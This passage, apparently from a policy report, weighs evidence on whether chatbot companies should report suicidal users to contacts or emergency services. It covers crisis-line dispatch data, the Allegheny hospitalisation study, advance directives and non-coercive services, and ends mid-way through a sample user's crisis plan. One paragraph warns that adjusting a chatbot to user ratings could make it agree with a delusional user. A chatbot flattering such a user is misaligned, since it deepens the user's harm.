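In 2020 Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published a study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent did so because they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some thought would follow if they admitted even mild thoughts. The study included only people who had hidden something, so it can't show how common hiding is, but it does show that some people stay silent to avoid being overridden and may overestimate how easily that happens. A clear explanation of what triggers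 an alert could reassure some of them.

A randomised trial offers better evidence about teenagers. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 pupils at Californian high schools. In some recordings the doctor promised confidentiality, and in others the doctor didn't mention it. The promise raised the share of pupils willing to disclose sensitive matters, including their mental health, from 39% to 47%, and the share willing to seek care in future from 53% to 67%. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. The pupils were imagining a visit and were not in crisis, but the trial suggests that admitting to exceptions modestly reduces teenagers' willingness to return.

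The nearest match to a monitored chatbot is the software many American schools use to scan pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, nearly six in ten pupils at monitored schools agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring. Survey answers may exaggerate how much pupils hold back, but any who stop typing about suicide on a school laptop may still be thinking about it.

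The evidence that telling others discourages disclosure is stronger than the evidence that it leads to deaths. Edwards's homicide study is the only one that links lost disclosure to deaths, and its result may be too large to be true. The harm also depends on who gets the alert. A user who has picked her best friend as a trusted contact has little reason to hide her feelings from the chatbot, but the possibility of a police visit could stop someone who has already been through one from confiding in it. Such fears can be reasonable. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, one participant feared that going into hospital would leave her husband without care.

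Danger to others justifies more disclosure than danger to the user alone. A person whom a user threatens has not agreed to the risk and may have no other way to learn of it. A credible threat therefore outweighs the user's wish for secrecy, even if reporting makes some other users more guarded. Reviewers should also consider who besides the police needs to know, since the campus police knew about Poddar's threat but Tarasoff did not.

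When the danger is only to the user, a company has milder options to try before telling anyone without permission. The chatbot can ask whether the user would agree to involve someone and whom they would choose. The 34-year-old woman who does not want her sister to know may be willing to name a former colleague. If she says she will act tonight and refuses every suggestion, the case for calling emergency services is much stronger. But most people flagged for suicide risk are not in that position, and for them a police visit could damage their trust and prevent nothing. Even in her case, whether the call helps depends on who responds and what they do.

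## What happens after forced rescue and involuntary hospitalisation

A company that calls the emergency services hands the user over to people it doesn't control. Responders may save someone who has already attempted suicide, or may take a frightened person to a locked ward and leave them worse off. Crisis lines have had to decide whether to make these calls for decades, and researchers have tracked what happened to people who were then hospitalised.

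### When a crisis line sends help without consent

Active rescue means intervening in a crisis without the person's agreement, usually by sending emergency services. Most of the American evidence comes from 988, a network of more than 200 local centres. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the network now receives over 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor must first try to involve them in keeping themselves safe, then look for the least invasive step that would work. If the person still can't or won't act, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must send emergency services with or without consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours. The centre must check that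 responders reached the person and must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

The duty to send help began as a response to neglect. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on calls to an earlier American network, including 33 from people whose suicide attempts were already under way. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports that the centres sent emergency services to only six of these callers, and that this failure led to the first national guidelines.

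Few crisis-line calls lead to dispatch without consent. Drapeau, who works for the organisation that runs 988, analysed reports from centres that took nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls, and did so without consent on 0.8%, or about a quarter of the calls they judged to involve imminent risk. At that rate, 988 counsellors would now send help without consent more than 3,000 times a month, assuming about two-thirds of 988's contacts are still phone calls.

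988 Lifeline tells the public that over half of its dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's figures for these centres, 43% did, and the share exceeds half only if one leaves out the people whom responders could not find. However, some involuntary dispatches do not overrule anyone. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) also counts dispatches as involuntary when people are medically unable to agree, such as a caller who has lost consciousness, and few people would object to an ambulance for them.

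Whether a call leads to a dispatch also depends on which centre answers. Among four centres in 2007, the share of calls that did ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls to eight centres in 2012, all from people whom the counsellor thought at imminent risk. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6% of these calls and with it on 19.1%. They reported that the risk fell enough during 39.1% of the calls to make a rescue unnecessary.

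The severity of the risk partly explained how often counsellors sent help without the caller's collaboration. They did so on nearly half the calls when an attempt was in progress. But volunteers intervened without the caller's agreement on 43% of their calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Counsellors were also three times as likely to do so when they felt the caller was not engaging with them. Some of those callers were probably in greater danger, but others may have held back because they feared an intervention they hadn't agreed to.

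None of these figures shows whether the callers were better off. Gould and colleagues relied on forms that counsellors filled in straight after each call, and they did not follow anyone up. KFF cites a study in which suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower after 988's launch than expected from earlier trends. If 988 caused that fall, it could have done so through the conversations, the rescues or the local services that developed at the same time.

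### Lines that will not do it

Trans Lifeline, an American phone service run by and for transgender people, does not send emergency services to a caller in danger unless the caller asks. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists exceptions for credible threats to someone else and for laws on reporting child abuse. The service's reasons mostly concern what happens after a rescue. Police may mistreat a trans caller, and a visit can reveal to parents that a young caller is transgender, after which the parents throw them out. A poor caller can lose their home over an ambulance bill. The service argues that these same pressures make its callers suicidal, and that callers talk more openly once they know nobody will report them.

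The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they would feel unsafe doing so. About a quarter of all respondents said a crisis call had brought them into contact with police or emergency staff. Since only about 30% had ever called a hotline, that figure probably includes calls that other people made about them. Trans Lifeline reports good results from its approach but has not compared its callers' survival with that of people who called 988. Some of its callers may have died when an ambulance could have saved them.

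Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024), in *The Problem With 988*, want every line to adopt a similar rule. They collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through a crisis, partly funded by Trans Lifeline. Their strongest complaint is that 988 advertises itself as confidential without mentioning that it may send the police, and that officials would not tell them how often this happened or how it ended. Drapeau's figures give some indication of how often police are sent but don't cover the outcomes. He also cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring law enforcement.

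### When the police arrive

In many places an emergency call about suicide brings armed officers. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites studies of arrests, injuries and shootings that followed such calls. Trans Lifeline gives the example of Kayden Clarke, a suicidal trans man whom police killed.

In 2016 Sarah DeGue and colleagues examined 812 deaths from police use of lethal force in 17 American states and classed about 22% as related to mental health. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* gives a similar figure, 21%, and compares it with the 5% or less of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 21% also includes substance use disorders and any other mental illness.

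These figures are shares of deaths, but a company needs to know the risk per visit. American police kill roughly 1,000 people a year, and a fifth of that is about 200. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations a year, many of which begin with the police. A visit therefore very rarely ends in a killing. Nobody keeps a reliable national count of mental health calls or of injuries during them, so the exact risk is unknown. It may be higher when the report comes from a chatbot company rather than a relative, who can usually tell officers whether there is a weapon in the house and what will calm the person down.

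### The Allegheny County study

The best evidence on what hospitalisation does to people comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative, doctor or police officer there can ask for someone to be evaluated, and the police usually take the person to an emergency department. A doctor, who need not be a psychiatrist, then has two hours to decide whether mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others. If so, the doctor can order up to five days in hospital, and a court can extend the stay.

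Comparing the people whom doctors admitted with those they sent home reveals little about the effect of hospitalisation. Doctors try to admit the people in most danger, so admitted patients might die more often even if the hospital helped them. When Emanuel and colleagues made this comparison, they found no clear difference in deaths or violent crime. Their better method relied on chance in how patients were assigned to doctors. A doctor who finished one case took the most urgent one waiting, so a patient's doctor depended largely on who was free. Doctors near the lenient end of the range admitted 64% of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end admitted 93%.

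Suppose a strict doctor and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The strict one admits 900 and the lenient one 600. If the strict doctor would also admit everyone the lenient one does, both would admit 600 and both would release 100. Only the other 300 get a different decision. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die, admission must have caused those deaths among the 300:

effect of admission = (difference in death rates) / (difference in admission rates) = 0.3% / 30% = 1 percentage point

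Neither the patients nor the doctors chose whom they saw, so the two groups of patients should otherwise be alike. A drug trial also relies on random assignment, but here chance determines which doctor a patient sees and only partly determines the treatment.

Emanuel and colleagues applied this reasoning to 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They included only adults under 65 having their first evaluation, because hospitals sometimes match returning or elderly patients with a particular doctor. They also compared only doctors who worked the same shifts at the same hospital. Doctors admitted 78% of the patients. About 43% of the patients were judgement calls, whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not.

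In those judgement-call cases, admission roughly doubled the risks it was meant to reduce. Within three months of the evaluation, it raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

The most likely explanation is that hospital stays disrupted people's lives. Over half of the patients had worked in the year before their evaluation. Admission cut earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, or 19%, though Emanuel and colleagues could match pay records for fewer than half of the patients. The loss was concentrated among people with longer stays. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, admission raised the share who entered one within a month by 1.5 percentage points. After discharge, admitted patients were no more likely than released patients to receive outpatient care or fill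 antipsychotic prescriptions.

### How far to trust the result

The method depends on the assumption that doctors affect deaths and crime only through the decision to admit. This seems reasonable, since different doctors treated the patients on the wards. Emanuel and colleagues also looked for signs that strict doctors saw different kinds of patients, and found none.

A more worrying choice was to leave out everyone who agreed to enter hospital voluntarily, including some people who may have signed themselves in after a doctor decided against detaining them. If lenient doctors more often persuaded suicidal patients to stay, leaving those patients out would make their doctors' results look better than they were. The paper calls its findings preliminary and covers only one county. Its main measure combines suicide with overdose, so it can't show how much suicide alone increased. A criminal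 charge doesn't prove that the person committed a crime.

The result applies only to patients on whom doctors would disagree, not to those whom every doctor would admit or every doctor would release. Hospital could have saved many lives among the patients whom every doctor would admit, but the method could not detect this because there are no similar patients at home to compare them with. The judgement calls are also particular to Allegheny, where doctors admit patients unusually readily. In 2012 a man who had previously been involuntarily hospitalised shot nine people at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, killing two, which may have made doctors cautious about releasing patients. In a county that admits only its most severely ill patients, the borderline cases would be sicker and might benefit from admission.

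Emanuel and colleagues estimate that admission causes about 17 extra deaths a year among people for whom admission is a judgement call. They calculated this from an effect more than twice as large as their three-month result, which would give about seven deaths.

Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of being sent for an evaluation, which is closer to what a chatbot company would trigger. County officials rule on most requests from families, and some approve 73% while others approve 95%. Using the same method, the researchers found no clear effect on deaths or violent crime. The estimates leaned towards harm but were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The firm evidence of harm therefore concerns the hospital stay, and the effect of being sent for an evaluation remains uncertain.

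### Coercion and what patients remember

Force may also do harm beyond the loss of work or housing. Jordan and McNiel (2020) studied 905 American psychiatric patients whom researchers had interviewed every ten weeks for a year after discharge. Two-thirds had felt coerced into hospital, and 19% of the whole group attempted suicide during the year. Those who had felt coerced were more likely to attempt suicide, even after Jordan and McNiel adjusted for known risk factors.

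This fits the fear that force drives people away from help, but doesn't prove it. A patient who sees no hope may resist admission, feel coerced and later attempt suicide, all because of the same despair. Researchers can't statistically adjust for a difference they didn't measure. But if feeling coerced does cause suicide attempts, staff could prevent some of them without releasing anyone, by listening to patients and explaining decisions honestly.

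The experience itself can also be traumatic. Berring and colleagues cite an analysis in which between 25% and 47% of patients had post-traumatic stress disorder after coercive measures. Many psychiatric patients have lived through earlier trauma, so coercion may not have caused every case. Berring and colleagues also report that some patients stop seeking treatment because they fear being coerced again, while others come to see the episode as part of their care.

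### Suicide after discharge

The weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital are among the most dangerous in a patient's life. *Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the suicide rate in the first three months after discharge was about 100 times the global rate, and about 200 times for patients admitted because of suicidal thoughts or attempts. The global rate is about 10 per 100,000 people a year, so 100 times that rate is roughly one suicide per 400 patients over three months.

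Hospitals admit people because they are in danger, so one would expect a high suicide rate after discharge even if treatment had saved many of them. Critics of forced hospitalisation sometimes treat this rate as proof that hospitals cause suicide, but it could also mean that the care was good and ended too abruptly. Patients lose the routine of the ward and their contact with its staff, and often wait for an outpatient appointment.

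*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish national study, searched earlier research and found that most studies reported a higher risk of suicide after involuntary care, while a few found a lower risk or no difference. Many of these studies were small or lacked a comparison group. Researchers often counted suicide attempts because deaths were too rare, but only about one attempt in twenty ends in death, and an intervention that reduces attempts may not reduce deaths equally.

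Stricter conditions inside hospital do not clearly help either. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* describes a 15-year comparison of matched patients on locked and open wards. Patients on locked wards made more suicide attempts, and locking the wards did not seem to prevent more suicides. Even with matching, though, staff may have placed the patients they worried about most on locked wards.

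### Compulsion in the community

Only a randomised trial can fully remove this problem, and researchers have run several on compulsory treatment outside hospital. Under a community treatment order, a patient leaves hospital on conditions such as keeping appointments, and doctors can recall them. Tom Burns and colleagues tested these orders in England in the OCTET trial, published in 2013, by randomly assigning 336 patients with psychosis to an order or to an older form of supervised leave. The typical patient spent 183 days under compulsion in the group assigned to orders and 8 days in the group assigned to leave.

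After a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. Burns, who had supported the orders, concluded that the trial did not justify restricting patients' liberty in this way. In 2017 Steve Kisely and colleagues combined OCTET with two American trials, covering 749 people, and found no clear difference in readmissions, social functioning or quality of life. Patients under orders were less likely to become victims of crime, which is a benefit if the finding is reliable.

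OCTET is good evidence that months of extra compulsion did not keep people out of hospital. It is weak evidence about suicide, because a trial of 336 people would have too few deaths to compare. Some patients in the leave group also later received an order, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. Clinicians entered only patients for whom they were unsure which arrangement was better, so the trial, like the Allegheny study, tested compulsion only on uncertain cases.

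### Does detention save lives?

Forced rescue almost certainly saves some lives. A person who has already begun a suicide attempt and cannot agree to treatment may die without an ambulance, and nobody would run a trial that withheld one. It is harder to establish that detention helps people who have not begun an attempt.

In 2009 Isabelle Hunt and colleagues compared 238 patients in England who had died by suicide within three months of leaving psychiatric hospital with 238 who had not. Patients detained during their last admission were less likely to have died, as were those with more intensive aftercare. Patients who had discharged themselves were more likely to have died. Detention may have protected people by keeping them in hospital until they recovered. But doctors also detain people for psychosis or danger to others, and some of those patients may never have been at high risk of suicide.

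*Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a review, describes a large analysis of American veterans' records. Hospitalisation was associated with a lower risk of a suicide attempt over the next year among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, but not among those who had suicidal thoughts or had made an attempt two to seven days earlier. The analysis covered both voluntary and involuntary hospitalisation, and it could adjust only for what doctors had recorded.

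Confounding can make detention look deadly, because doctors use it on people who were already likely to die, or protective, because detained patients get closer attention after they leave. The veterans' data and the Allegheny study have different weaknesses, but both suggest that hospital helps most when danger is clear and recent. That is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though only the Allegheny study relies on something close to random assignment.

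### What a lower threshold would add

Even a strict threshold for calling the police covers the users in the clearest danger, so when a company lowers its threshold, most of the people it adds are less certain cases. A woman who says she has already begun an attempt would get an ambulance under either threshold. The lower one might add a woman who has had suicidal thoughts for months and says, ambiguously, that she won't be around much longer.

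As a rough calculation, suppose the company sends police to 1,000 more users, 400 of them enter hospital on a decision that other doctors would have disputed, and one suicide attempt in twenty ends in death. The table considers two groups of added users. In the first, 14% would otherwise attempt suicide, as in the earlier example of flags that had passed human review. In the second, flagged under a looser threshold, 5% would. The Allegheny result could mean that hospitalisation adds one percentage point to anyone's risk of death or that it doubles their existing risk, so the table shows both.

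| Added users who would attempt suicide | Deaths without any visit | Extra deaths if hospital adds one point | Extra deaths if hospital doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |

If hospitalisation adds a fixed risk, police visits to the 14% group must prevent more than four of its seven deaths to reduce deaths overall. In the 5% group, the visits would cause more deaths than they prevented, even if they prevented every suicide. If hospitalisation doubles the risk, the visits must prevent more than 40% of the deaths in either group. That is possible, but no study has shown it. All the inputs are guesses except the one-in-twenty figure and the Allegheny effect, and the calculation leaves out trauma, lost work and users who stop confiding in the chatbot.

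The Allegheny result would carry over only if many of the added users reached hospital. It concerns admission, so it would hardly apply if officers talked to them and left, or if doctors released nearly all of them. The users who were admitted would also need to resemble the Allegheny patients whose admission was a judgement call. In Allegheny, a relative, doctor or police officer had usually seen or heard something alarming in person. A company has only text, so the people it refers might be less ill on average. They could still lose a job by disappearing for five days, and those with a steady job and home have more to lose.

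The hospital and its aftercare also matter. A place that admitted fewer people, protected their jobs and arranged an appointment for the following week might do no harm and might help. Patients whom Allegheny doctors released had still seen a doctor and almost always left with a referral to outpatient care, whereas a chatbot user whom the company doesn't report may see nobody. A visit prompted by a report could therefore help by finding someone who no one else knew was in danger. Comparing admitted patients with released ones cannot measure that benefit.

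These uncertainties don't justify ignoring a user who is about to act, because the evidence of harm doesn't cover such cases. But the burden of proof is on a company that wants to send police to people in less certain danger, as Meta could do if it reads "imminent" broadly. Alerting a friend the user has chosen carries less of this risk, unless the friend calls the police.

A company could learn more about the effects of its reports by copying the Allegheny method. Its human reviewers presumably differ in strictness, as the doctors did. If it assigned flagged conversations to them at random and an independent body linked the users to hospital and death records, researchers could compare what happened to similar users under strict and lenient reviewers. Linking the records would itself intrude on users' privacy and would need strong safeguards. Without a study like this, a company that lowers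 its reporting threshold will not know how many of the reported users it helped.

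## Crisis plans agreed in advance and help without force

A company could ask users while they are well what they would want in a crisis, instead of having to guess later. Psychiatrists have debated this idea for more than forty years. Thomas Szasz, one of its first advocates, proposed a "psychiatric will" in 1982, in which people would decide while well whether psychiatrists could treat them by force if they later became psychotic. Psychiatrists would have to respect either answer. Many countries now recognise some version of this document.

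### Three kinds of plan

A psychiatric advance directive contains a person's instructions for their own care in a later crisis. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues, 2025) reports that most directives cover the signs that a crisis is starting, the treatments the person wants or refuses, where they would like to receive them, and whom staff should tell. A joint crisis plan covers similar topics, but the patient negotiates it with the care team. In a self-binding directive, the person agrees in advance to admission or treatment even if they object during the crisis. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens.

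The table draws mainly on Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

| Plan | Who makes it | What it can authorise | Can the person withdraw it in the crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | The person, alone or with help | Treatments they accept or refuse, and often someone to decide for them | Usually, though some American states forbid it once the person lacks capacity |
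| Joint crisis plan | The person and the care team | Care that both have agreed | Yes |
| Self-binding directive | The person and the care team | Admission or treatment over their later objection | Not in the circumstances it describes |

Whether doctors must obey a directive depends on the country. In Germany, they may not override one on the ground that treatment would be better for the patient. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Swiss doctors must follow a directive unless it breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. If they depart from it, they must record their reasons.

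Committed patients often have weaker rights. In England, doctors can override a detained patient's advance refusal of medication. Under the Mental Health Act 2025, they will need a second opinion and a "compelling reason" to do so, except in emergencies. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a "compelling reason" essentially means that the patient has also refused every alternative. The Act also creates "advance choice documents", and clinicians who don't follow one will have to give a reason, according to NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations. Camden Council expects no substantial changes before 2027, according to its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*.

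In the United States, the rules vary by state. Vermont once let the authorities ask a court to override the directives of committed psychiatric patients, but not those of other patients. Nancy Hargrave, whose directive refused psychiatric medication, sued, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the law discriminated against people with mental illness.

### What the trials found

*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial of 160 people in southern England with psychosis or bipolar disorder who had been in hospital in the previous two years. Half, chosen at random, negotiated a crisis plan with their psychiatrist and care coordinator, with a project worker as go-between. The patient alone decided the plan's content and wording. The other half received leaflets. Over the next 15 months, doctors used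 compulsory powers on 13% of the people offered plans and 27% of the others.

However, compulsion was only a secondary outcome. The difference in hospital admissions (30% against 44%), one of the trial's main measures, could have been due to chance. Only 36% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and some of those who declined said that nobody would take notice of the plan.

In the CRIMSON trial, reported in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 569 patients of 64 English teams to a joint crisis plan or usual care. Doctors detained 18% of the patients with plans and 20% of the others, but the result was so uncertain that the plans could have cut the odds of detention by about 40% or raised them by about as much. Patients with plans rated their relationships with staff slightly better. But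 some sites never fully put the plans into practice, and combined them with routine review meetings that did not actively take up patients' preferences.

In France, patients wrote directives with help from peer workers, who have used psychiatric services themselves and are trained and employed by services to support others. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been hospitalised involuntarily in the year before the study. Over the following year, 27.0% of those offered a directive and a peer worker had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

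The French plans seem to have made admissions voluntary more than they prevented them. In the control group, all 79 people who entered hospital did so compulsorily at least once. In the directive group, 70 people entered hospital and 17 of them did so only voluntarily, so 26 fewer people had a compulsory admission. Following the directives in a crisis could explain at most 22 of those 26, because only 29 people used theirs and staff followed it in 22 cases. Time with a peer worker and the thinking that went into the document may also have helped.

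*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two pooled analyses in which advance plans reduced involuntary commitment by 25% and 23%. The first combined five trials, including Henderson's and CRIMSON, but not the later French one. Without the one trial at high risk of bias, the estimate fell slightly and became compatible with no effect. Plans have had less effect on admissions overall. Nine of 11 controlled studies in a 2024 review, *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, found no clear difference.

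We can learn little about suicide from these trials, because most participants had psychosis or bipolar disorder and the trials were too small to compare deaths. A more relevant study tested joint crisis plans in people with borderline personality disorder, in which self-harm is common. *Crisis-focused psychosocial interventions for borderline personality disorder* reports that the plans made no clear difference to self-harm over six months, although 85% of those who had one would recommend it. With 88 participants, the study could have missed a real benefit or harm.

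The evidence for safety plans is more encouraging. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. Over six months, 3.0% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study did not randomly assign hospitals to offer the plans, and the phone calls may explain much of the difference.

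### Why the same plan can fail

*Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the two English trials to clinicians' commitment. In Henderson's trial, a senior nurse known to most of the teams ran the meetings, and most clinicians took part in the shared decisions. CRIMSON's facilitators were less senior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not engage. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* reports that 221 people (78%) in CRIMSON's plan group completed a plan, compared with 55% in the successful French trial, so a shortage of plans was not the problem.

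This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect in the smaller trial, whose data were compatible with a reduction in compulsion as small as 5%. Both trials are consistent with a modest real benefit.

It is less clear who should help write a plan. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) reports a Dutch trial in which courts ordered the admission of 10% of the group whose plans were made with a clinician, 16% of the group whose plans were made with a patient advocate, and 26% of the group with no plan. Clinicians know what their service can deliver, but a patient may find it harder to refuse something in front of the person who could later detain them. Help of some kind does seem to matter, since only 7% of Tinland's control group wrote directives, although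 they could also do so.

### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

People usually write ordinary directives to avoid force, but they write self-binding ones to make sure force is used in time. A German patient with bipolar disorder told Potthoff et al. about a manic episode during which the patient's own colleagues tried and failed to have the patient committed. The patient "really destroyed a lot of things" and often wished afterwards that the colleagues had succeeded.

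The Netherlands has a specific law on self-binding directives, which *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares with the position in Germany and England. A person making a directive must be at least 16 and write it with their clinician, and an independent doctor must confirm that they have capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and when it must stop. Legal authorisation can then take more than four weeks, and a manic episode may already have caused harm by then.

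Supporters and opponents of self-binding directives both appeal to autonomy. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found the claim that the directives promote autonomy in 38 and the claim that they diminish it in 26. Supporters rely on precedent autonomy, the idea that a person's earlier, competent wishes should govern once they can no longer decide. On this view, a doctor who holds a manic patient to the patient's own earlier instructions is not being paternalistic, because the patient chose the restriction.

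Some opponents of self-binding directives cite Mill's rule against selling oneself into slavery, but a directive can last only a few weeks, and the person can rewrite it afterwards. Others object that the person in crisis may differ so much from the one who signed that the earlier self has no authority over the later one. This objection is harder to answer in dementia, where the earlier self will not return, than in mania. A manic episode usually ends, and the person who comes out of it has to live with the debts and broken friendships.

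The more serious difficulty is timing. If a patient still has capacity, their refusal is a change of mind, and Laureano and colleagues describe wide agreement that doctors must respect it. Yet people want these directives partly so that they get help at the first warning signs, when they may well still have capacity. A directive that takes effect only after capacity is lost may come too late, but one that takes effect earlier overrules someone who can still decide. The case for following the patient's earlier wishes is strongest when the patient clearly cannot decide, the restriction is short, and someone independent has checked both.

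The patients, relatives and professionals in Scholten's studies worried that relatives or doctors might push someone into signing, or that nobody would find the document when it was needed. They worried less about personal identity, which concerns philosophers more.

### Services that avoid force

People writing a crisis plan can choose only from the help that exists. Someone who writes "no police and no locked ward" needs another place to go or someone other than the police who can come to them.

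Home treatment teams and houses run by former patients are the alternatives with the best evidence, because researchers have tested both in randomised trials. In 2005 Sonia Johnson and colleagues assigned 260 people in crisis in north London either to a team that could visit them at home around the clock or to the usual services. Those with the home team were much less likely to enter hospital in the next eight weeks. Such teams reduce the need for hospital, but they can still help to arrange a detention.

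Peer respites, where people usually stay for a few days, put Judi Chamberlin's idea of crisis houses into practice. In a trial reported in 2008, Thomas Greenfield and colleagues assigned 393 Californian adults facing commitment to either a locked ward or an unlocked house managed by former patients. Symptoms improved more in the house, and its residents were far more satisfied. The trial tested only one programme, and it doesn't establish that an open house is safe for someone at imminent risk of suicide.

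The psychiatrist Loren Mosher founded Soteria in California in 1971. It was a home where mostly non-professional staff lived alongside young people with psychosis and gave them little medication. A 2008 review by Tim Calton and colleagues found three controlled trials of this approach, with 223 participants. Residents did at least as well as patients in ordinary care while taking much less medication. These results are promising for early psychosis, but three small trials can't rule out serious harm to a few people.

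In Open Dialogue, developed in Finnish Lapland, a team meets the person and their family, ideally within 24 hours, and discusses every decision in front of them. The Finnish services reported very good recoveries from first episodes of psychosis, but Abbie Freeman and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in 2019 and judged most of the evidence to be low quality. Trieste's open-door centres have operated for decades with little compulsory treatment, so a whole city can run such a system. But cities have not been randomly assigned to the Trieste model, so the centres' effect is hard to separate from that of local housing, jobs and family support.

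Non-police crisis teams answer emergency calls in place of armed officers. Denver, for example, sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some calls. In 2022 Thomas Dee and Jaymal Pyne found that reports of minor crimes fell by 34% in the areas the programme served, with no sign of a rise in violent crime. They did not measure whether the people it helped were healthier or more likely to survive. However, sending an unarmed team removes the danger, present in the police visits described earlier, that a responder will shoot the person in crisis.

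All these services depend on the person accepting help. They make a chatbot user less likely to decline everything on offer, but they cannot resolve what to do if the user still declines.

### Bringing plans to chatbots

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots adopt several of these practices. The first is role induction, in which a therapist explains at the start what they can offer, what they will keep confidential and where their help ends. Chatbot users rarely get such an explanation, because many start with something else, such as computer programming, and confide only later. They discover the limits when a safeguard interrupts the conversation, and participants in earlier studies felt shocked and rejected when this happened. Pendse and colleagues propose that the chatbot explain its role when the conversation first turns to mental health,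 ask what support the user wants, and keep the answer for later.

They also propose an opt-in advance directive in which the user would describe how they behave when a crisis is coming, what helps and whom they trust. The chatbot could then suggest a particular friend, or question a frightening belief in a way the user had requested. A third proposal is based on titration, the process by which a psychiatrist adjusts a drug's dose to the patient's response. The chatbot would regularly ask which kinds of reply help and let the user see how a different approach would have gone.

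Pendse and colleagues propose these designs but report no trial of them. They accept that explanations and forms could put people off, and suggest measuring both users' sense of agency and their willingness to keep using the support. Titration seems the riskiest idea, because a user who is becoming delusional may rate agreement as the most helpful reply, whereas a psychiatrist watches for side effects that the patient hasn't noticed. Pendse and colleagues would keep the adjustments within fixed safety rules, and those rules would have to cover this case.

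Directives often fail because nobody can find them, which is why *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues for digital versions. A chatbot has an advantage over paper here because it could have the plan available as soon as the user types one of the warning signs, though an ambulance crew would still not see it.

The software could also revise the plan based on what the user writes, which is more dangerous. Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues (2021), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a preference inferred by AI could influence decisions until it permanently replaces what the patient really wants. They recommend letting patients decide whether and how AI is used in their directive. A chatbot should therefore propose changes and let the user accept or reject them.

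ChatGPT's Trusted Contact is one part of such a directive, because the user decides in advance who may hear about a crisis. But the user doesn't describe their own warning signs or which replies help, and has no say in how serious a situation must be before OpenAI sends an alert. Choosing a contact also doesn't limit what else the company may do. Since the user can withdraw at any time, Trusted Contact is closer to an ordinary directive than to a self-binding one.

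### One user's plan

The 34-year-old woman who did not want her sister to know about her suicidal thoughts is now feeling better. With a peer worker's help, she writes a plan for the chatbot. Her former colleague Maya and a neighbour have agreed to be contacts.

| Part of the plan | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Warning signs | I stop answering friends, write to you after three in the morning, and say people would manage better without me. Complaining about job applications is normal for me. |
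| Replies that help | Ask me directly whether I might act today. Keep it short. Suggest the text line, because I won't phone. Don't repeat the number if I've said no. |
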